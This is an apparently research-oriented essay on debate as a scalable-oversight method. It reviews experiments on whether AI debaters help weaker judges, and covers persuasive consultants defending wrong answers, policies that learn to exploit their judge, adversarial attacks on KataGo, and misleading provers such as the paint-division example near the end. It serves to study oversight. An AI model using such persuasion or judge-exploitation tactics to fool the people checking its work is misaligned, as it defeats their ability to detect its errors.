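Debate beat randomly chosen pixels in every row of the results, but much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to one digit. A liar who can switch digits partway through doesn't have to keep one story consistent. Many of the successful lies passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player couldn't disprove an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

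The experiment has no condition in which a helpful player picks all the pixels without an opponent. Some of the improvement over random pixels may therefore come from choosing informative pixels, not from the contest.

The pixel game is also limited evidence about debates in language, because its debaters could reveal only genuine pixels. Debaters using language can make claims that are false, misleading or impossible to check, phrase them confidently and invent quotations. A search program can thoroughly explore a game of six moves, but not every possible argument in English. The researchers also assigned the honest role, so they showed that honesty usually wins this game without showing that training would make a model honest.

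### Four conditions

The argument for debate needs all of the following:

1. The critic can find the flaw.
2. Exposing the flaw pays the critic better than bluffing.
3. The judge can check the narrowed dispute.
4. The turn order does not hand one side the win.

Some simple arithmetic connects the first three. Take a critic that always argues against the proposer's answer. Suppose it can find a real flaw in a share *f* of wrong answers. The judge upholds a real flaw with probability *e* and the critic's best bluff with probability *b*, whether or not the answer is right. If *e* is larger than *b*, the critic exposes the flaws it finds and bluffs the rest of the time. The judge then accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones by

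*f*(*e* − *b*).

With *f* = 60%, *e* = 80% and *b* = 30%, the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the critic's bluffs also worked 80% of the time, the judge would accept 20% of each, so its verdicts would carry no information about correctness.

The 40% is also an average over two kinds of wrong answer. The judge accepts 20% of those with a flaw the critic can find and 70% of those with a flaw it can't, the same rate as for correct answers. In the selection model from the previous section, the ratio of the second kind to correct answers would therefore stay constant, however long selection continued.

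Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied whether a judge can settle a dispute in a limited number of turns. Their debaters reveal true facts one at a time, and the judge updates correctly on each. Optimal play leads to the right answer if each debater can reveal as many facts as the question depends on, but the result can be as wrong as possible if the question depends on even one more fact than each debater can reveal.

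For example, suppose a claim is true only if all five of its parts hold. The judge initially thinks each part is equally likely to hold or fail, and each debater can reveal three facts. The honest debater shows that three parts hold, while the opponent reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the claim a 25% chance of being true, even though it is true. The problem disappears if the honest debater can assert that all five parts hold and challenge the opponent to name one that fails. For this reason, Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims that bind the debater who makes them are probably critical to debate.

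Turn order also matters in their model. With optimal play, going second never hurts and often helps. In the pixel game, the honest player did better going second in every reported comparison, by as much as 17 percentage points. To offset this advantage, Irving and colleagues suggest letting debaters speak simultaneously, running each debate in both orders, or giving one side a handicap, as in Go.

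Swapping the order is also a useful test because it doesn't require knowing the truth. In Kovařík and Carey's model, if the judge's final belief is 40% in one order and 70% in the other, optimal debaters may give answers at least 15 points from the truth. Getting the same belief in both orders is weaker evidence, since both can lead the judge to the same wrong belief.

### Why optimal play is a strong assumption

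In the altered version of the small game, where the proposer's answer is wrong, the critic can beat argument B only by choosing B2. If it chooses B1, the proposer wins, so a single missed move produces a convincing error. In a long debate, the critic may have to find the right move many times in a row.

The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that an honest debater may need to simulate an exponential number of steps to play the winning strategy. In the prime-counting game, both sides need exact counts, which no real model could produce for numbers hundreds of digits long. A winning reply can therefore exist that neither debater can find, a problem that later protocols try to reduce.

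Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters close to optimal play will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead the judge, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument". They also describe how training could go in circles. If both debaters become honest, they could lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and lying might start to win debates again.

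This kind of cycling occurs in simple games. *GARIP* (2026) tested six training methods on rock-paper-scissors and measured how much a perfect opponent could gain against the resulting strategies, where 0 means no gain. Plain self-play by gradient ascent finished at about 2 and never settled, while the other five methods finished below 0.03. Cycling isn't inevitable in debate, since Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling when they matched debaters from nearby points in training.

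Go is a more worrying example because Irving and colleagues cite its self-play programs as grounds for hope. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. An attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateur players could beat the attackers. The attacker won mainly by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo's developer later trained it on examples of such attacks, but according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker still won 56% of its games against a version that searched 65,536 positions per move.

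The rules of Go decide the winner without error, so KataGo can't have lost because its opponent fooled the judge. The strategy that beat it had never come up in its games against itself. Similarly, a proposer trained by self-play may keep making an error that its critic never learned to attack.

### One set of weights on both sides

A debater much stronger than its opponent might get away with lies. Irving and colleagues therefore see an advantage in using the same weights for both debaters, which makes them about equally capable. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. The opponent could then easily discover deliberate lies, but would still have to convince the judge.

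However, many convincing errors are not lies. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying requires believing the claim to be false. A debater that believes a wrong answer may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one. Its activations would show no intent to deceive, and an opponent with the same weights may share the mistaken belief. In the typing problem, a critic that also assumed letter 9 must be typed first in the afternoon would have no reason to write "5, 9, 2".

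Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues that identical debaters gain nothing from debating. In Young's model, *K* is the best score the stronger model can reach alone, and *η* measures the useful knowledge that only its opponent has. Debate improves the score by

√(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

If *K* is 0.6, debate adds less than 0.01 when *η* is 0.1 and 0.4 when *η* is 0.8. Two copies of one model have an *η* of 0, so debate between them adds nothing.

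Young's model also assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly. Convincing errors can't exist under that assumption, so Young's result doesn't rule out a benefit when the judge is weak. Shared weights rule out only the help that depends on the critic knowing something the proposer doesn't. The critic can still show the judge something that both debaters know and the judge doesn't. It may also notice a mistake that the proposer overlooked, because it has a different task and does its own reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic could not see the proposer's private reasoning.

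Training two separate models takes about twice the memory. Using them would make their mistakes less alike, but not fully independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that different language models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that model judges favour models similar to themselves. A critic from another developer may therefore miss the same flaw as the proposer, and a judge that resembles both may miss it too.

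## Did more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

In two experiments from 2024, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by selecting the best of several drafts, while Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained theirs. Both teams also tested consultants, who argue to the judge with no opponent. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate in Khan and colleagues' experiment and no more accurate in the other.

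### A story the judge cannot read

Both teams used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues took questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. They kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds had answered correctly. In each debate, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the wrong answer that earlier readers had rated most tempting.

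The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge saw only the debate, not the story. One of Arnesen and colleagues' debates is about why a family is travelling together. One debater says the family wants to colonize new planets and quotes a character who hopes to build a community and have many children. The other says the motive is money and quotes a grandfather boasting about his hundred million dollars. The judge has to decide which quotation better explains the trip.

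Khan and colleagues gave each debater up to 150 words in each of three rounds. A consultant got 300, so judges read the same amount in both set-ups.

The researchers made debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-n, in which the debater wrote up to 32 drafts of each speech. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge, read each draft next to a stock reply from the opponent and estimated how likely the draft's answer was to be right. The debater used the draft with the highest estimate. In another method, critique-and-refine, a model that could read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote the speech. Neither method used the correct answer, and best-of-n produced the more persuasive debaters.

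### Elo ratings

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns the results of many matches into one number per player. If two debaters have ratings *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>).

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A debater rated 200 points higher than its opponent has a 76% chance, and one rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set the rating of Anthropic's Claude 2.1, with no selection among drafts, to zero. GPT-4-Turbo, using the best of 16 drafts, scored 141, which means it should beat Claude 2.1 in that setup 69% of the time.

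The ratings came from a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimization. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, so no debater could earn a high rating by getting easier answers to defend. A debater won whenever the judge chose its answer, right or wrong, so the ratings measure persuasiveness rather than honesty.

To measure judge accuracy, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. They also gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If *A* is the first rating minus the second, the formula predicts that a judge watching two copies of the same debater will be right with probability

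1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*A*/400</sup>).

### Accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy

Higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts, and the correlation was strong. It also held for two other judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose preferences had not been used to select the drafts. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher ratings.

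Part of this pattern could come from comparing different models. The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than anything else, and a better model may also understand the story better. But accuracy also rose when Khan and colleagues kept the model the same and increased *n*, so persuasion had its own effect. This effect was weaker when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the drafts.

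In consultancy, increasing *n* made the judge less accurate. Consultants defending wrong answers gained more from the increase than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

The table gives judge accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants using best-of-16. The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 21 people who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The figure for people with no help comes from a separate test on 24 questions.

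| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds.

Khan and colleagues also gave human judges two less persuasive debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. People were less accurate with these than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though the model judges had rated Claude 139 points higher. What persuades a model judge may therefore differ from what persuades a person. This test also changed both the language model and the amount of optimization, so it can't separate their effects on human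 judges.

### Why an opponent changes the direction

Some of the fall in consultancy follows from arithmetic. Suppose the judge accepts correct answers from consultants with probability *p* and wrong ones with probability *q*. Half the consultants defend each kind, so judge accuracy is

½ + (*p* − *q*)/2.

If consultants win 90% of the time on average, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 60%, even if the judge accepts every correct answer. If they always win, accuracy is exactly 50%. Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan and colleagues' judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. At that rate, its accuracy with those consultants must be below 60%.

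Debate has no such limit because one debater's win is the other's loss. The debater defending the truth can also become more persuasive, and if both sides improve equally, the gains cancel out. The invented ratings below show what happens when one side improves more than the other.

| Effect of optimization | Correct side's rating | Wrong side's rating | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 70 | 0 | 60% |
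| Both sides gain 100 | 170 | 100 | 60% |
| Correct side gains 150, wrong side 100 | 220 | 100 | 67% |
| Correct side gains 100, wrong side 150 | 170 | 150 | 53% |

When both debaters are equally skilled, accuracy need not fall as they become more persuasive, but it rises only if the correct side gains more from the added skill. Khan and colleagues rated the two sides separately and found that the correct side did gain more. This is a little surprising, because the wrong side's drafts varied more in score, so best-of-n selection had more room to improve that side's arguments.

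The human judges' mistakes suggest a reason. These judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was defending a wrong answer. These consultants quoted lines that seemed to support them and avoided the lines that would have proved them wrong, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

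In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the debater didn't quote a line in the story that clearly settled the question. Choosing evidence better helps most when there is decisive evidence to find, and a debater defending a wrong answer usually has none.

### Training debaters against copies of themselves

An earlier attempt at training had found no clear benefit. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training debaters based on Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, also with hidden stories. Each debater gave one speech without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other. The debaters' Elo ratings rose, but judge accuracy showed no strong relationship with them. Training the judge on the correct answers did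 raise its accuracy on new questions, from 73.1% to 77.7%.

Arnesen and colleagues started with Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and taught it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. They then trained it through self-play. At each of its turns, the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each one. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debates that followed from it.

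The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two outputs and penalizes it for moving far from where it started. If the two speeches earned rewards *r*<sub>0</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub>, the target probability of preferring the first was

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−7(*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)</sup>).

If one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the training target was about 80%. If the speeches left the judge 52% and 50% confident, the target was only 53%, so pairs of speeches that did about equally well had little influence on training.

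Before fine-tuning, the GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with consultants 72% of the time, even when they had no training in persuasion. Arnesen and colleagues also fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts so that it would start out equally likely to side with or against a consultant.

On 433 test questions, the fully trained debater beat the version trained only by imitation 82.5% of the time, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (*p* < 0.000001). Consultants also became more persuasive, winning about 50% of verdicts, up from 36%. With a less agreeable judge, accuracy in consultancy stayed flat instead of falling.

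A gain of four percentage points in accuracy is small compared with the increase in persuasiveness. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for instance, the correct side's advantage would have grown from about 190 Elo points to 230. The correct side would have gained only about 40 points more than the wrong side, and most of the new skill would have helped both.

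Debaters and consultants learned different habits. By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants quoted fewer, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. Debaters' win rates with the training judge had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the training judge.

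### How much of the benefit came from rebuttal?

Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy to find out which part of debate was helping. Ensembled consultancy runs one consultancy for each answer and averages the judge's scores. Double consultancy shows the judge both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. The table gives average accuracy over all stages of training.

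| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points in the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate came from hearing a case for each answer and comparing the cases directly, which doesn't require rebuttal. Single-round debates, in which the debaters couldn't respond to each other, also led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. Khan and colleagues similarly found that extra rounds didn't improve accuracy, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became a worse judge after the second round.

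These experiments therefore only weakly support the idea that lies lose because opponents refute them. But an opponent may still matter during training. Judges were nearly as accurate on average with double consultancy as with debate, but their accuracy did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debaters gain less than consultants from repetition and bluster because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one, a comparison that only the debaters faced in training.

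### Was consultancy a fair comparison?

Consultancy looks bad partly because experimenters make half the consultants defend wrong answers. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that the consultant should choose its own answer and be trained to be as convincing as possible. The user then accepts the consultant's choice.

A judge who is often fooled might still train an accurate policy. Suppose the judge accepts 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones. If consultants are assigned correct and wrong answers equally often, the judge is right only 54% of the time. But a consultant that can choose its answer will learn to always give the correct one if correct answers are more likely to win on every question. If the wrong answer is easier to defend on a fifth of the questions, and the consultant can identify those questions, it will be right 80% of the time. Roger also notes that in Khan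 and colleagues' data, consultants with correct answers remained more convincing even after optimization.

Julian Michael, a co-author of the self-play study, replied under *Open consultancy* that debaters can choose their answers too, so the fair comparison is with a debate that allows this. Michael defended the even split as a measure of how much a judge learns. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. Roger accepted that debate gains the same benefit when its verdicts train the policy that picks the answer.

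Akbir Khan questioned the assumption that correct answers are easier to defend. An argument that √3 is rational and an argument that it is irrational might each convince a judge who sees only one of them, but a judge who sees both has to choose. How convincing an argument is depends on what the judge can compare it with, so even if correct answers are easier to defend in debate, they may not be in consultancy.

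In a test with prompted models, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judges were much worse at catching a wrong answer when a consultant had chosen to argue for it than when a debater had. However, the consultants had not been trained to be convincing. Commenting on the study, Roger said researchers should train a consultant to be convincing and let it choose its side, to see whether it would end up arguing for what it believed.

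Roger's post acknowledges that ordinary training on a judge's verdicts is close to that experiment. The policy that answered 128 to the typing problem chose its own answer and was trained to convince a judge, with no opponent arguing against it. Kenton and colleagues found that such policies learned to exploit the judge, so letting the policy choose did not remove the problem. Roger's objection still weakens the 2024 comparison, because a fall in accuracy when consultants are assigned answers doesn't show what happens when a policy can choose.

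### From better verdicts to better answers

Both 2024 experiments assigned debaters their sides, and the trained debaters practised defending wrong answers as often as correct ones. Neither experiment tested whether a policy trained on the judges' verdicts would itself answer more questions correctly.

What a policy learns from the judge's decisions depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random or systematic, as in the selection model. If the correct answer wins 77% of debates on every question, a policy could learn to answer every question correctly. If the judge always gets the same 23% of questions wrong, the policy will learn the wrong answers to those questions.

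Khan and colleagues' results with human judges are somewhat encouraging. Several people judged each question, each reading a newly generated debate. Combining up to six verdicts, weighted by the judges' confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so most of the mistakes varied from one judge or debate to another. But with only 47 questions and little optimization, the experiment can't show whether debaters trained for longer would find mistakes that judges make consistently.

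Both experiments used light optimization. Khan and colleagues selected from at most 32 drafts, whereas Gao and colleagues tested their reward models by selecting from up to 60,000 samples. Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of preference training on a small model. An early rise in accuracy doesn't rule out a later decline, as the selection example above shows. Arnesen and colleagues also consider the link between debater skill and judge accuracy ambiguous among Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a weaker link across a wider range of tasks.

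Khan and colleagues also imposed strict word limits so that debaters couldn't win simply by writing more, since GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments even when shorter ones were more truthful. Debaters trained with reinforcement learning may learn to exploit other biases that nobody has thought to guard against.

Finally, the debaters came from models whose earlier training encouraged honesty. They sometimes conceded when defending wrong answers, and critique-and-refine made this more common. Khan and colleagues adjusted their prompts to make concessions rarer, but a model without that honesty training might defend wrong answers better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* later found that models were more persuasive when defending what they believed, which favors the right answer only when those beliefs are correct.

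Full reinforcement-learning tests followed in 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls the test results promising but describes judge exploitation as an open problem.

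## Does someone in the debate need access to the truth?

In both 2024 experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not, so the judge had something to learn from them even if they argued badly. Debate might help much less when a stronger model and a weaker judge look at the same problem and differ only in how well they reason. Some methods also use a program, a reference source or an answer key from outside the debate to check the models' claims.

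### Short debates about a story the judge could search

The first tests on QuALITY questions used human writers and found no benefit from their arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories and defend either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts. 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could search the whole story and click on an excerpt to jump to its place in the text.

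The table shows the workers' accuracy. The rows separate questions by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers, and careful readers rated it most tempting | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers rated it most tempting, but it did not fool hurried ones | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

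Excerpts raised accuracy in every row, and adding the arguments lowered it slightly. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

The writers had not answered each other, so a rebuttal might have helped. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by paying writers to attack the existing arguments and giving 16 selected judges five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw only the story and excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, which was not a significant difference. Paying judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure produced no benefit either.

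Some arithmetic helps to explain why debate struggles in this setting. Suppose a judge working alone is right on a share *s* of questions. Hearing a debate corrects a share *g* of the judge's mistakes and talks the judge out of a share *h* of the correct answers. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *s*)*g* − *sh*.

If arguments correct 50% of a judge's mistakes (*g*) and spoil 15% of the judge's correct answers (*h*), a judge who starts at 50% accuracy gains 17.5 percentage points, but one who starts at 80% loses 2. The same arguments can therefore help a judge who knows nothing and harm one who already knows a good deal. The workers in the first row were 73.3% accurate with excerpts, and at that level arguments help only if *g* is more than about 2.7 times *h*.

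### Longer debates about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story. Nineteen people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

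The judge's score was

log<sub>2</sub> *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% without reading anything scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong, so it pays to admit doubt.

| Who argued | Set-up | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
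|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges were right ten percentage points more often in human debates than in human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Human debates were also the only sessions in which judges scored better on average than if they had answered 50% at the start. With GPT-4, there was no significant difference between debate and consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, compared with 60% when human consultants did, and an opponent adds little if the judge can already see through a lie. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people.

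Michael and colleagues give three reasons why their debates helped when the earlier ones had not. Their debaters always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie. Their judges could ask for clarification. The judges also couldn't skim the story themselves, so they had to rely on what the debaters showed them. The experiment changed all three at once, along with the debaters' skill, so it can't separate their effects.

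Later results make the extra rounds and the judge's questions less likely explanations. Neither helped in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. That leaves the hidden story and the skilled debaters as the most likely causes. However, the debaters in all these later tests were models, and people may make better use of extra rounds. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round.

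Access to the source also does not guarantee that a debater understands it. Arnesen and colleagues divided their questions into easy and hard ones. Debaters could read the story in both cases, but judges of debates were right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the hard ones. Judges were about nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both sets.

### What a verified quotation proves

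A judge can confirm part of a claim without reading the story when a program has already checked that a quotation appears there word for word. In the human debates, the judge saw 3.5% of the story on average and could trust that every highlighted word was in it.

An example from the two-turn experiment shows the limits of this check. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers accurately quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters usually want their captives unharmed.

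The other side replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove an absence, but a judge can notice that the opponent, who would gain from quoting a line about bounty hunters, hasn't produced one. The program confirms that quoted words appear in the story, and what the opponent quotes or fails to quote is evidence about the rest of it.

The opponent matters because many genuine quotations can still mislead. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, more than the two debaters together, yet judges were less accurate than in debates. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges couldn't get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. This was also the most common problem in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

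### When everyone sees the same material

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In five text tasks, on mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, the judge and debaters saw the same material. The ninth task combined text with images, which the judge could also see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying ability served as judges.

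Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks. The table compares debate with the harder baseline, in which the judge answers alone without the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

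When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Giving judges the article helped all four more than debate did. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from debate. The Gemini 1.5 Pro judge was the same model as the debaters, so they were no more capable than the judge. On the image task, debate also had no significant benefit over answering directly (*p* = 0.11).

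Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that the Gemini 1.5 Pro judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winning argument. A debater who knows the truth is of little use if the judge can't follow the explanation. Debates about a hidden article demand less of the judge, because the debater can often supply a fact the judge lacked.

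Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a weaker link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy than Khan and colleagues did. They compared the same four models and a fifth debater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that used the best of four drafts. On tasks with a hidden article, judges reached somewhat more accurate verdicts with higher-rated debaters, and the advantage of defending the truth grew slightly with debater skill. On the other text tasks, neither the debaters' ratings nor judge accuracy varied much. Choosing the best of four drafts appeared to make the debater more persuasive but did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

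Debate also has a drawback when the stronger model is usually right. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could choose its answer, it picked the correct one on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so a judge who always agreed with it would also score 88%. Judges on these tasks were more accurate with a consultant that chose its own answer than with a debate in which one side chose. They caught more wrong choices with debate, but they also doubted correct ones more.

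These 2024 models were prompted to debate and judge without being trained for either role. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that the judges' earlier training had prepared them to answer questions directly, which would favour the baseline. The results are therefore weak evidence about what trained debaters could achieve, but they show that debate's success with stories hidden from the judge didn't carry over reliably to reasoning tasks.

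### Checking one claim outside the debate

If the judge can't tell whether an objection is sound, an external validator might be able to. In *RLAC*, the critic names one way in which the policy's output probably fails, and a validator tests for that failure. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the output fails the test, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if it passes. The critic can't win by making a sound claim look suspicious, because the validator checks the claim itself.

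One check can be enough because a single failure makes an output wrong. Let *R*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if output *a* passes check *c* and 0 if it fails. The output is fully correct when

min<sub>*c*</sub> *R*(*a*, *c*) = 1,

meaning that even the check most likely to expose a flaw finds none. Testing every possible check may be impossible, so the critic learns to find the one that fails. The policy trains to raise the average value of *R* while the critic trains to lower it.

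The researchers applied this to short biographies, using FactScore, a tool that checks individual facts against Wikipedia, as the validator. An open model with 8 billion parameters wrote eight-sentence biographies of people it had not trained on. Before training, these averaged 22.5 correct facts and 12.0 incorrect ones. After training, they averaged 24.3 correct and 3.0 incorrect, and the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 438,949 checks, compared with 76,800 with the critic. Training on a fixed reward model, with no outside check, reached 72.3%.

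The same approach worked for code, where the critic proposed test cases. The trained model averaged 56.6% across several benchmarks, up from 55.1%. A competing method that ran a fixed set of tests averaged 55.9% and executed 7.86 million tests during training, about 40 times as many as the critic's approach. Accuracy rose only slightly, so the main benefit was efficiency.

Two further runs with a 4-billion-parameter model separate the effect of the critic from that of the validator.

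| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Real validator, critic never learns | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Real validator, critic learns | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training against a critic achieved nothing without a truthful validator, as the formula *f*(*e* − *b*) from the discussion of why an opponent might help would predict. Random verdicts uphold real flaws and bluffs equally often, so *e* equals *b* and the reward carries no information. With a truthful validator, even the frozen critic helped, although the policy partly avoided its criticism by stating fewer facts. In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

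The biography results are weakened by the use of FactScore both to supply the reward and to measure the outcome. If the policy had learned to exploit errors in FactScore, the reported scores would not show it. The method also works only for claims that can be checked against something outside the debate. Wikipedia gives a singer's birth date, but it can't show whether a long proof is sound or a program is easy to maintain.

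### Retraining the judge against a misleading opponent

Another way to use the truth is to train the judge on it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this for school mathematics problems with known answers. The policy (the "prover") wrote solutions, and a much smaller judge (the "verifier") scored them. The goal was for the judge to accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones, even those designed to fool it.

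In each round of training, the judge first learned from correct and incorrect solutions labelled with the ground truth. The policy then trained against that judge in two roles. It was rewarded for correct and convincing solutions in its helpful role, and for incorrect but convincing ones in its misleading role. The next judge trained on a mixture that included these new solutions, among them the incorrect ones that had fooled the previous judge.

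In one problem from a late round, two flatmates split the cost of paint. They have 1,150 square feet of wall to cover, and a gallon covers 400 square feet. The misleading solution calculates the area correctly but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons at $50 a gallon, or $100 per flatmate, when they need three gallons and owe $75 each. That division is the solution's only error, whereas misleading solutions from early rounds often contained several obvious mistakes.

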